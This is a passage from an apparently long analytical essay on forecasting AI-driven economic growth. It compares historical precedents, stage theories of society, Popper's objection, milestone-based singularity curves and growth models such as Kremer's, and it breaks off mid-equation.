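Suppose that yearly growth before the Industrial Revolution typically differed from its average by about 5 percentage points (its standard deviation), largely because harvests varied. If growth followed a bell curve, it would have exceeded 0.7% in about 45% of years. In a modern economy that averages 2% growth with a standard deviation of 4 points, growth of 20% would be four and a half standard deviations above the average, which a bell curve would produce about once in 300,000 years.

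Clancy then measures the whole British acceleration in standard deviations. Growth rose by 0.95 percentage points, or 0.19 standard deviations in the example. A rise of 0.19 standard deviations today would be about 0.8 points (0.19 × 4), taking growth from 2% to 2.8%. Clancy's own calculation also gives about 2.8% for the frontier economies. By 2100, this would leave people almost 80% richer than 2% growth would, but it is far short of a tenfold acceleration.

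Most of the gap between 2.8% and 20% comes from treating the British change as an amount added to the growth rate instead of a multiple of it. Adding the same 0.95 points to 2% gives about 3%, without using standard deviations or dividing by a number close to zero.

Year-to-year variation may not be the right yardstick for a lasting change. Good and bad harvests mostly cancel out, while a permanent rise in growth compounds. Britons in 1700 had lived through many years with 1% growth, but no one had lived through sixty years that averaged 1%.

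If growth fluctuations are independent from year to year, comparing long averages instead of single years leaves the equivalent rise today at 0.8 points, because averaging over 64 years divides the standard deviation by eight in both periods. The equivalent changes only if good and bad years cancelled more completely in one period than in the other. Harvest failures usually reversed quickly, which would make the British acceleration more exceptional than Clancy's measure implies. But American growth has also returned to about 2% after depressions and wars, which would reduce the equivalent rise today.

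A more serious problem is that yearly noise and lasting growth have different causes. If medieval England had had steadier weather and half as much yearly variation, the later acceleration would have been twice as many standard deviations, and the same method would predict growth of about 3.5% today. The medieval English climate has no bearing on what AI can do, so it shouldn't affect the forecast.

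Average growth can also rise because bad years become rarer. An economy that grows 3% in half its years and shrinks 2.9% in the other half averages almost nothing. If it shrinks in only a third of years, it averages about 1%, even though its good years are no better. This fits the findings of *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015), which uses annual figures for six countries. Living standards rose in the long run before the Industrial Revolution, but sustained growth is recent.

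If fewer bad years explain much of the British acceleration, rich countries cannot repeat most of it, because they already grow in most years. Suppose a country grows 3% in five years out of six and shrinks 2% in the sixth. Its growth averages about 2.2% a year, and eliminating recessions would raise that only to 3%. This gives some support to Clancy's conclusion without relying on his yardstick.

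The test is therefore a good answer to the retort about the 1700s. People then had already experienced growth at the rate that later became normal, whereas nobody today has experienced 20% growth in a frontier economy. The 2.8% figure is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that the next lasting change will be proportional to ordinary fluctuations.

Tamay Besiroglu, who debated Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, sees more support in the precedents. He argues that accelerations on roughly this scale are perhaps a historical norm, and that growth above 10% has happened many times, including in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. These countries were catching up by copying existing technology and methods from elsewhere, which the most advanced economies cannot do. Still, the cases show that people can build factories, ports and housing fast enough for growth of 10% a year,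 which is evidence against the claim that construction limits alone rule it out. Besiroglu concludes only that, given this history, economists should judge the case for 20% growth on its merits instead of dismissing it in advance.

### Electricity, cars and computers

AI could instead belong with the major inventions that came after the Industrial Revolution. Economists call steam engines, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies because they are useful across nearly the whole economy and lead to further inventions.

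American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. In passages that Conversable Economist quotes, Charles Jones lists the major technologies introduced over that period. Edison began experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and within fifty years electricity had transformed factories and cities. Engines, aircraft, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet followed. Many of these inventions also automated parts of research. Yet none of these technologies appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

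Computing is the closest comparison to advanced AI. Jones points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. That is about 40% growth a year for half a century. Computing reached nearly every office, yet the economy as a whole kept growing at 2% a year. Someone in 1970 who knew only how much cheaper computing would become could easily have forecast explosive economic growth.

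But the steady 2% has two possible explanations. General-purpose technologies may have little effect on growth. Or, as the same post suggests, the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. AI might then keep growth from falling. Direct extrapolation gives about 2% in both cases, but under the second explanation it would be wrong to conclude that AI makes no difference.

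Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to replace human labour in most or all tasks would change growth in a way that earlier automation did not. A business can buy more electric motors or computers, but it still needs people to work with them, and the supply of people grows slowly. If machines could also do the people's work, investment could expand the workforce, which none of the inventions on Jones's list made possible.

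Older machines replaced workers at one task and made other workers more valuable. In an IMF account (2025), the spinning jenny made yarn cheap in the 1760s, so manufacturers needed more weavers and weavers' wages rose. Later, other inventors mechanised weaving, and the hand-loom weavers fell into poverty, but the economy as a whole still had plenty of jobs that no machine could do. By this reasoning, electricity is a precedent for AI that takes over many tasks but leaves some essential ones to people, not for AI that takes over nearly all of them.

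Erdil and Besiroglu's reply deals well with the rival precedents, but it also weakens the case for using the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. If AI differs from electricity because it would replace labour in general, it differs from steam engines and cotton mills for the same reason. A forecaster who relies on this difference is predicting from a mechanism that has never operated in any economy, and British growth in the nineteenth century provides little evidence for the forecast.

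A record of steady growth does not rule out a later growth explosion. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI leaves output only 4% higher by 2040, but a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. So even economists who emphasise bottlenecks can model decades of ordinary growth followed by an explosion.

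### Constant gains between breaks

Philippon and his co-authors think that productivity, the output from a given quantity of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year. They call this pattern additive growth.

Callum Jones and colleagues describe American productivity as rising by a constant amount each year, about 0.025 if the 1947 level is set at 1. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1% after 60 years. By 2019, constant gains give a level of 2.8, whereas steady 2.5% growth would have given 5.9. Economists have long puzzled over why productivity growth slowed. On this account, the percentage rate fell because the yearly gain stayed the same while the level of productivity rose.

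To test this, the paper fits additive and exponential models to data from 1947 to 1983 and uses both to predict productivity from 1984 to 2019. The additive model's predictions closely match actual productivity, while the exponential model's are too high. In a panel of 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts have errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. Even in Taiwan during its "miracle" decades, productivity rose almost linearly.

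Such a result could be due to chance, because a straight line and a gentle curve are hard to tell apart over only 70 years. Philippon checked this by simulating 5,000 economies with exponential growth. The additive model outperformed the exponential one by more than a chosen margin, about the size of its lead in the actual data, in only 2% of the simulations, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow. That is good evidence against steady exponential growth in postwar America. It doesn't establish that the path was exactly straight, and Jones and colleagues accept that a slightly curved one would also fit.

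The size of the yearly gain occasionally changes. Philippon finds that the yearly gain in American productivity increased around 1930, and that the yearly gain in British output per person increased around 1650 and 1830, and links these changes to general-purpose technologies. The dates come from two countries and two measures, so they don't form a single series. The increase around 1930 is large. With productivity set at 1 in 1890, Jones and colleagues estimate a yearly gain of about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950.

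Philippon credits this break to the large-scale use of electricity, while Charles Jones cites electricity as an example of a technology that left growth unchanged. The two views are compatible because Philippon measures growth in amounts and Jones measures it in percentages. Steady percentage growth requires ever larger yearly gains, so those gains can jump while the percentage rate holds steady. Whether electricity counts as a regime change therefore depends on which measure one uses.

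If no new break occurs, the additive model predicts that the productivity growth rate will keep falling, from about 0.8% a year now to about 0.5% in 2100, and eventually towards zero. People would still get richer by a larger amount each year, because investment adds to the gains from productivity.

A break like the one around 1930 would multiply the yearly gain by 3.5, raising productivity growth today from 0.8% to about 3%. Output per worker would grow faster than productivity once investment caught up, probably at a little over 4%. This is a rough estimate from one historical break, but it is close to Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% and far below 20%.

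The additive model cannot predict when a break will come. Jones and colleagues note that neither of their models could have predicted the change of the 1930s, so both models' forecasts for the 1950s were much too low. Even with the correct model of growth, a forecaster in 1925 would have been wrong about the next generation. The additive model is therefore useful for forecasting growth when no break occurs, but it tells us almost nothing about whether AI will cause one.

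### Choosing the comparison

These precedents give very different forecasts for rich countries.

| Comparison for AI | Growth in output per person |
|---|---|
| British acceleration, as a multiple | about 30% a year |
| British acceleration, as an added amount | about 3% |
| British acceleration, in standard deviations (Clancy) | about 2.8% |
| Electricity, engines and computers (Charles Jones) | about 2% |
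| Another productivity break like the one around 1930 | a little over 4% |
| Additive growth with no new break | slowly declining |

Three of the six rows use the Industrial Revolution as their precedent and draw on the same British figures. Even forecasters who agree on this precedent can reach estimates that differ tenfold, depending on how they extrapolate from it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had an argument of this kind on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could go from unremarkable to far more capable than everyone else within weeks or even hours. He compared this with the origin of life and the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection worked as slowly as before, yet it produced a species that quickly outclassed every other animal. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, which spread through many places as people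 copied and traded each other's improvements, without any single farm or factory taking over the world.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected very fast change, but their comparisons led them to disagree mainly about what would grow that fast. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project would, and Hanson thought the whole world economy would. That difference matters more than the growth rate to anyone worried about who will control advanced AI.

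Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a comparison legitimate. Hanson wanted categories that had already proved useful across many cases, while Yudkowsky wanted cases with the same underlying cause. But there had been too few transitions for Hanson to test his categories many times, and Yudkowsky was relying on a mechanism that nobody had yet observed.

A reference class is easier to defend if the forecaster can tell what belongs in it before seeing what happened to growth. "Innovations that greatly accelerated growth" fails this test, since every member accelerated growth by definition and nobody can know whether AI is a member until growth has risen. "Technologies that spread through the whole economy" passes, and a short list might include farming, writing, printing, steam, electricity, the combustion engine and computers. Two of those seven, farming and steam, came with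 large accelerations in growth. That share is only a rough guide, because a longer list would probably lower it, but it does take into account technologies that came without a large acceleration.

A theory can narrow the choice further if it explains both the accelerations and the steady periods. Erdil and Besiroglu favour a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output again. AI could restart this loop if machines did the work of extra people. Clark warns that nobody has yet found a simple explanation for the Industrial Revolution, which is a reason not to trust any one theory too much. But the feedback theory gives forecasters something they can check about AI itself, namely how much human work a machine can do and what it costs to build and run.

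## Stage theories of society and the objections to them

People used the past to predict how the next society would be organised long before anyone fitted curves to world output. They divided history into stages, explained why each stage gave way to the next, and used the same explanation to predict the stage after their own. Several of these forecasts are old enough to check against what happened.

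### Marx's modes of production

Marx's *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) lists four stages of society: Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois (capitalist). Marx distinguished them by who owns the land and tools and on what terms everyone else works. In his account, technology and skills improve under one set of property rules until the rules start to hold them back, and then a period of revolution replaces the old rules with new ones. He expected capitalism to be the last stage built on class conflict.

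In *Capital Volume One*, Marx predicted how capitalism would end. Large capitalists would ruin smaller ones, so ownership would pass into fewer and fewer hands. Workers would become poorer and more numerous, but also better organised, because factories brought them together. Eventually they would take over the means of production. Marx thought this would be much quicker and less violent than the rise of capitalism, because the mass of the population would be dispossessing a few people rather than the other way round.

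Marx was partly right about concentration, since large firms came to dominate many industries, but wrong about poverty, since the diet and housing of British workers improved in the second half of the nineteenth century. According to McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, the theory also implied that the revolution would come first to England, the most advanced capitalist country. It came instead to Russia, where most people were peasants. The Soviet government took over industry and farmland quickly, within about twenty years, but it used enormous violence, and private ownership returned in the 1990s.

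The general theory is harder to check than the forecast. Marx held that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. Nobody can measure how much room is left, so a supporter can always say that capitalism has survived because it still has room to develop them.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm, introducing an edition of Marx's *Pre-Capitalist Economic Formations*, called the list of stages "brief, unsupported and unexplained". Marx and Engels later dropped the Asiatic stage and began the list with tribal society.

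### Rostow's stages of growth

The American economic historian W. W. Rostow set out to replace Marx's sequence with one that did not end in revolution. *The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow, 1959) describes five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity, and high mass consumption. During take-off, which lasts about two decades, investment rises to at least 10% of national income and growth becomes normal. A mature economy has applied the technology of its day to most of its resources.

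Rostow observed that an industry usually grows fast when it is new and then slows down, so an economy can keep growing only if new leading industries replace the old ones, as steel, chemicals and electricity replaced railways. He gave politics a larger role than Marx did. He thought that many countries modernised because a stronger power had humiliated them, and that a mature society could choose to spend its wealth on welfare, consumer goods or power abroad.

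Rostow also noticed that countries reached maturity roughly sixty years after take-off began, and admitted that he had no argument for why they should. In his later book, *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he suggested that sixty years of compound growth and three generations accustomed to progress might explain the interval, but he warned against being dogmatic about it.

This rule can be tested on countries that had not yet matured when he wrote. He dated the take-offs of India and China to the 1950s, so both should have matured in the 2010s. China was by then the world's largest manufacturer, which seems to fit the rule. But it had suffered a terrible famine around 1960, and its long run of fast growth began only after the reforms of 1978. If the real take-off came with those reforms, China should mature nearer 2040.

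In India, more than two-fifths of workers were still in farming in the 2010s. Even that doesn't clearly refute Rostow, because he counted the Soviet Union as mature when a similar share of its workers were in farming.

Rostow was more cautious about what would follow mass consumption. He called it impossible to predict, but guessed that Americans were losing interest in extra goods and having more children instead. The birth rate had risen from 18 per thousand to about 25, and he cited an official forecast that there might be 240 million Americans by 1980. By the mid-1970s the birth rate had fallen to about 15, and the 1980 census counted 227 million Americans.

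He had good reason to be careful with such figures. In the same passage, he mentioned an official 1946 forecast that the population would reach 165 million in 1990, but it passed that number in the mid-1950s.

He also thought that a time when people no longer needed to work for material reasons was "not all that far off". American income per person has more than tripled since then, but most adults still work for pay.

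### Surges and production revolutions

The economist Carlota Perez uses shorter stages. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five surges, each starting with a breakthrough: mechanised cotton spinning in 1771, the steam railway in 1829, cheap steel in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and the microprocessor in 1971. In her account, investors put money into the new industry until a bubble forms and bursts. Governments then change the rules, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy in a period of broad prosperity.

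Perez wrote just after the dot-com crash of 2000, so her theory suggested that a golden age could come next if governments made the right reforms. Rich countries instead had another financial crisis in 2008, followed by slow productivity growth. She later treated the two crashes as one long turning point. This is a reasonable reading, but it makes the theory hard to test, because its supporters can blame the lack of a golden age on governments that failed to reform.

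The gaps between the starts of Perez's surges are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. They average 50 years and show no sign of getting shorter. Adding these gaps to 1971, when the fifth surge began, would put the start of a sixth between 2004 and 2034. AI could be that sixth surge, but Perez regards it as a later part of the fifth. Her sequence therefore doesn't settle whether AI is a new revolution or the continuation of an old one.

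Leonid Grinin, a Russian theorist of history, divides history since foraging into only three stages, which begin with the agrarian, industrial and cybernetic production revolutions. In his scheme, each revolution has three phases, in which new methods are invented, then spread, and finally mature. He dates the start of the cybernetic revolution to the 1950s and expects its final phase to begin in the 2030s or 2040s. Systems that regulate themselves with little human control would then become common, starting in medicine.

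This forecast cannot be checked yet. The evidence for it is two completed revolutions, and Grinin derived the three phases from those same two.

### An economy of emulated minds

Hanson, whose growth-rate forecasts use the same sequence of foragers, farmers and industry, made a much more detailed social forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em", short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to behave as that person would.

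In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says that if another transition on the scale of farming or industry lies ahead, a good guess for its source is AI in the form of ems, sometime in the next century. He expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities. Most would be copies of the best few hundred humans, and they would typically run at about a thousand times human speed. Their wages would barely cover the cost of running them. All humans would have to retire, but as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer. The whole era might last only a year or two. (At a thousand times human speed, a career that feels like a century takes about five weeks, so that would still be enough time for ten or twenty careers in a row.)

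Very little of this comes from the historical sequence, which suggests that another transition might happen and could be large, but contains nothing about brains, cities or wages.

The prediction about wages comes from ordinary economics. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em and employers will pay $5 for its work. Anyone who can copy ems then profits by adding more of them, and the competition pushes the wage down to nearly $1. Hanson's claim that humans must retire depends on how similar ems are to humans. Ordinary software and people differ so much that each can be better at many tasks, whereas an em is so like a person that if it is better at one job, it is probably better at most.

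The book's predictions about values draw somewhat more on history. Hanson argues that people drift back towards the attitudes of foragers as they get rich, and that hard-working, poor ems would be more like farmers. This inference from past eras also needs a theory of why poverty made farmers think as they did.

Each part of the forecast therefore needs its own evidence. The argument about wages would not be affected if farming had never sped up growth. But even if past transitions had followed a regular pattern, that argument would fail if nobody could copy ems cheaply or if the law limited the number of copies.

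### Popper's objection

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against historicism, his term for the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. Marx was his main target, but the criticism applies to anyone who forecasts the next stage of society from the order of the previous ones.

Popper began by distinguishing laws from trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, so people can test it on new cases, while a trend is a fact about one particular history. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of a caterpillar. Watching a single caterpillar grow, however closely, would not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. We know it will because we have seen other caterpillars do so, but there is only one human history to observe.

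This objection is less damaging to Rostow's earlier stages, because many countries had industrialised and he could compare them. Later countries copied earlier ones, so the cases aren't independent, but they are better evidence than a single case. No country had gone beyond mass consumption, so he had to guess what came next from the American baby boom.

Popper also pointed out that a trend lasts only as long as its conditions do. Marx had described a steady accumulation of machinery and other means of production. Popper replied that this was unlikely to continue if the population shrank rapidly. In his view, people who believe firmly in a trend fail to imagine what could end it.

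Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that such long-range predictions work because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself.

His last argument is that we cannot predict the part of history that depends on new discoveries. New knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. McDonough gives the example of Marx's own books, which were themselves new knowledge. Capitalists could read about the revolution Marx predicted and change their practices to prevent it.

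Several writers have defended the search for regularities in history. The philosopher Richard Hudelson, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible, and that Marx did not confuse trends with laws. Hobsbawm, in *Looking Forward*, argues that the structure of a society limits what can happen in it and makes some outcomes more likely than others. The Marxist Novack, in *Understanding History*, also argues that history has regularities, and that people can use them to foresee where society is going.

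The argument about knowledge also proves less than it seems to, because people can often predict what a certain kind of discovery would do, even though nobody can describe the discovery itself in advance. A doctor in 1920 could not have described penicillin, but could have predicted that far fewer people would die of infected wounds if there were a drug that cured infections.

*Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's statement that his argument is compatible with predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He also accepted that people can sometimes explain a trend.

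### A conditional version of Marx's forecast

The best reply to Popper uses that concession. If we know which conditions produced a trend, we can forecast that the trend will continue while those conditions last, or return if they recur. Marx's prediction that workers would get poorer is a good test of this approach because we know how it turned out.

Wages stay low if there are always more people looking for work than jobs. Rostow thought Marx had taken from the classical economists an essentially Malthusian view of the labour supply, in which the number of workers keeps up with the demand for them. Marx himself put more of the blame on machines, which threw people out of work. But birth rates fell as countries industrialised, the growing economy created jobs faster than machines removed them, and wages rose.

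Marx's unconditional forecast about wages was wrong because he assumed that the supply of labour would keep exceeding demand. A conditional version holds up quite well: if supply does keep exceeding demand, wages will stay close to what it costs to keep a worker alive.

Ems would bring the condition back, because their owners could copy them as fast as demand grew. Hanson's prediction about em wages is therefore close to Marx's prediction about human wages. I find this argument much more persuasive than one based on the order of past stages.

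However, we could have reached the same conclusion from supply and demand without knowing that feudalism came before capitalism.

The sequence of stages is still easy to extend to an economy without paid labour. Feudal lords got other people's work by controlling land, and capitalists get it by paying wages. If machines do the work, their owners need neither serfs nor employees. But we can't infer from the sequence who will own the machines. Marx expected common ownership, while Hanson expects retired humans to live on their investments and advises them to acquire assets or insurance in advance. Marx's reason for expecting common ownership is weaker in such an economy, because it relied on workers whom factories had brought together and whose labour the owners needed.

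### Milestones that arrive ever faster

Some writers list many milestones instead of choosing a few large stages. The best-known list, compiled by the forecaster Theodore Modis from earlier lists, begins with the Milky Way and ends with the internet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it to argue that change is accelerating towards a singularity. The physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list, running from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, analysed both.

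Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, print the two lists in full. To measure the pace of change, they take the time between one milestone and the next and divide 1 by it, so a gap of 50 years gives a rate of 0.02 milestones a year. The rates follow these curves, where t is the calendar year:

Modis–Kurzweil list: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov list: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

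The first curve reaches infinity in 2029 and the second in 2027, much as von Foerster's population equation did in 2026.

A list can produce such a curve even if nothing has accelerated. Suppose exactly one important event happens every 100 years. A historian making a short list remembers recent centuries much better than older ones, and so picks events that are 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years old.

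| Age of event in years | Years until the next event on the list | Equally important events left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 31 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 15 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 7 |
| 800 | 400 | 3 |
| 400 | 200 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

Milestones on this list seem to arrive 32 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. If we plot the gaps between milestones against their ages on two logarithmic axes, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the points form a perfectly straight line.

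Each gap is half the age of the event, so the rate is 2 / (present year − t), where t is the year of the event. This is almost the same as the published curves, and it puts the singularity at the date when the historian made the list. A historian who used the same method in the year 1000 would have found a singularity in that year.

Genuine acceleration could produce the same curve, so this doesn't prove that the real lists are an illusion. Few people would deny that daily life changed more between 1800 and 2000 than between 10,000 and 9,800 BCE. But we can't tell from the straight line how much of the pattern comes from history and how much from the choice of entries. The Modis–Kurzweil list has only 27 entries for ten billion years. Evenly spaced, they would be nearly 400 million years apart, and all of human history would fall into the last gap. Anyone who wants to include both the first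 stars and the internet has to put most of the entries close to the present.

Logarithmic scales also hide large disagreements. One list dates the control of fire to 325,000 years ago and the other to at least 600,000, but the difference is barely visible on a scale that runs from billions of years to a few.

Dating errors matter more near the present. Bellina and colleagues give the ages as years before 2020. That would date the last milestone on the Modis–Kurzweil list, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, to 2015, but scientists finished sequencing the genome in 2003. The ages fit the events much better if we count from 2000, which dates the last milestone to 1995. Shifting every date by 20 years would shift a fitted singularity by the same amount.

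If we start from 1995 and read the first equation as giving the gap after each milestone, the next four milestones were due around 2012, 2020, 2024 and August 2026. Each should rank with the Industrial Revolution. A supporter could suggest candidates, probably including advances in AI, but there is no agreed rule for deciding whether they are important enough, so the prediction is almost impossible to disprove.

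An earlier study by Korotayev made a related prediction with a clear date, putting the singularity in output per person in 2005. Bellina and colleagues note that this was close to the 2008 financial crisis but regard the match as a coincidence.

### Modis's criticism and the independent lists

Modis became one of the main critics of the conclusion Kurzweil drew from his list of milestones. He argued that rapid growth in nature usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He found that an S-curve also fitted the milestones, which implied that the pace of change was near its peak and would soon decline. His own record with S-curves is mixed, since the one he fitted to internet use levelled off much too low. But he was right that the same milestones can support opposite forecasts.

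Bellina and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the number of milestones will become infinite. They treat each innovation as a new combination of existing ones. Three elements can form seven combinations and ten can form 1,023, so the number of possible innovations grows very quickly. The number of milestones becomes infinite at a finite date if the model treats time as continuous, but if innovations arrive in separate steps, it grows extremely fast and remains finite at every date. Since real inventions arrive one at a time, they think the date of a singularity means very little. They also doubt some writers' suggestion that this date can show when growth will slow down, because the model leaves out the shortages and other limits that would cause a slowdown.

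Defenders of the pattern answer the charge of biased selection by comparing different lists of milestones. Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists, from sources including encyclopaedias and museums, and they showed much the same acceleration. Korotayev stresses that Panov worked independently of Modis and Kurzweil but arrived at a date only two years from theirs.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that one person chose the milestones to suit a theory, but a weak answer to the problem in the table, because all the compilers lived at about the same time and had read many of the same histories. If everyone remembers recent events better, all fifteen lists will share that bias, and their singularities will fall near the compilers' own lifetimes. Lists made several centuries apart would be a much better test.

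Records that officials made as events happened can also help, because hindsight didn't shape them. Bellina and colleagues looked at American patents since 1800, which clerks counted year by year. The number of patents grew exponentially, quickly until about 1860 and more slowly afterwards, and the curve shows no sign of a singularity. Patents are a poor measure of importance, and changes in the law affect how many people apply for them. But growth in this record slowed during the period in which the milestone lists show it exploding.

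## What growth theory adds to the historical pattern

Extending a historical growth curve cannot show when the trend will end. Growth theory can help because it identifies the conditions that make growth accelerate, and forecasters can check whether those conditions still hold. The best-known theory of long-run growth models the feedback between output, population and ideas. Economists disagree about how fast growth would become if AI restored that feedback.

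### People and ideas

The economic demographer Ronald Lee set out the theory in 1988. Kremer adapted it in 1993 and tested it on his list of world populations. The theory combines two older ideas. Malthus thought that population rises until people have only just enough to live on. According to Roodman, the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone.

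Kremer's simplest model has three steps. Output comes first:

Y = A × P^α

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent α is less than 1 because land is fixed. If α is 2/3, twice as many people on the same land produce only 59% more.

Next, population grows or shrinks until output per person equals the subsistence level, m:

P = (A / m)^(1/(1−α))

With α at 2/3, the power is 3, so technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

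Finally, each person has the same small chance of finding an improvement, and everyone can use it:

growth rate of A = c × P

Together, these equations make the growth rate of population equal to c × P / (1 − α). This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1, the law von Foerster fitted. For example, if 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year, population grows by 0.06% a year. Once there are 200 million people, they improve technology by 0.04% a year and population grows by 0.12%.

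Lee used a different formula for the same loop between people and ideas. In his model, each tenfold rise in population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology, instead of multiplying it by ten. Growth can still keep speeding up, but as Roodman points out, nothing ever becomes infinite. The doomsday dates therefore come from the choice of formula rather than from the loop itself.

### Kremer's tests

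Kremer compared the growth rate of world population with its size from 1 million BCE to 1990. For every extra billion people, population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and differences in size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table applies that slope to De Long's population figures before 1800 and to Roodman's for later years.

| Date | Population | Growth rate on Kremer's line | Actual growth rate |
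|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 million | 0.003% to 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 1–1000 CE | 170 to 265 million | 0.09% to 0.14% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 million | 0.2% to 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.7 billion | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.3 billion | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 2019 | 7.6 billion | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The line fits the data well from 1500 to 1970. For earlier periods it is wrong by a factor of two or more, first too low and then too high. Most of the variation that Kremer explained comes from the last few centuries, so a single acceleration after 1700 would also have produced a strong correlation. Garfinkel found the same weakness in other fits to the whole record.

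Kremer's other test relies much less on ancient population figures. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated several groups of people. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger landmasses should have developed better technology and denser populations, and they did. By 1500 there were nearly 5 people per square kilometre in Europe, Asia and Africa, about 0.4 in the Americas and about 0.03 in Australia. Tasmania had only a few thousand people, with simpler tools than people on the Australian mainland. On tiny Flinders Island, everyone had died out.

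This is good evidence that isolation and small populations hold back technology. But there are only five cases, and the larger landmasses also had more plants and animals worth farming, which could have produced much the same ranking.

### Falling birth rates

The loop stopped in the richest countries around 1880, Davidson's date for the demographic transition, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Lee had allowed for this by making population growth slow as technology advances.

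Once the number of people no longer depends on output, the theory predicts something close to steady growth. A more general version of the ideas equation shows why:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

R is the amount of research, λ measures how much extra research helps, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if research grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Technology then grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of research.

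Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy. American productivity has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950, and on this estimate that growth would require research to grow by 3.75% a year.

Charles Jones has proposed that steady economic growth ultimately comes from population growth, since a growing population supplies more researchers. Roodman finds this sensible but incomplete. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. Income kept growing partly because rich countries have put a rising share of their workers into research, which they can't do forever. If research grew only as fast as world population does now, about 1% a year, productivity growth would eventually fall to about 0.3%.

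Growth theory gives little support to the standard forecast of steady 2% growth. Roodman points out that steady growth almost never emerges from a standard model if every input can grow through reinvestment. Suppose an economy reinvests until it has doubled all its inputs. If output more than doubles, growth speeds up, and if output less than doubles, growth slows down. Only an exact doubling keeps growth steady. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that population or technology grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

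Erdil and Besiroglu cite as evidence for the theory that world growth stopped rising in the mid-twentieth century, when population growth was slowing in richer countries. They also note that long-run output growth has stayed near the highest rates of population growth, about 3% a year. This evidence deserves only moderate weight because economists built the models knowing most of this history. Some economists think institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of people looking for ideas, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is a reason for less confidence.

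### Theories with two regimes

Other economists treat the Industrial Revolution as a change of regime. In a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, firms can choose between an old technology that needs land and a new one that needs only workers and equipment. Both improve at rates set outside the model. The new technology is at first too unproductive to be worth using, but firms adopt it once its productivity crosses a threshold. Land then no longer limits growth, and extra people reduce output per person by less than before.

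Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory, published in 2000, gives parents a larger role. As population slowly rises, technology begins to improve faster. Education then becomes more valuable, because educated people cope better with change. Parents use their higher incomes both to have more children and to educate them, but eventually they choose to have fewer children with more schooling. Education speeds up technological progress further, and smaller families let income per person rise. Roodman calls this perhaps the most comprehensive theory of its kind, because it explains the long era of subsistence incomes, the Industrial Revolution and the fall in birth rates together.

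Neither theory implies another change of regime. Hansen and Prescott's model has only two technologies, so no further change can follow the move to the second. Galor and Weil's model ends with small families and steady growth. A theorist could produce a third regime by adding a technology that needs no workers, but the date and size of the jump would just reflect the numbers the theorist chose.

Hansen and Prescott's model suggests what kind of change to look for. In it, growth in living standards took off when a scarce input, land, stopped limiting production. The scarce input today is labour. The possibility that AI might remove this limit is a better reason to single out AI than its place in a list of eras. The model also fits the English evidence, in which Bouscasse and colleagues found that the falling importance of land mattered a great deal.

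### Machines that do people's work

Erdil and Besiroglu show how AI could restore the loop. They suppose that machines can do whatever workers do, so investment can expand every input:

Y = A × K^β

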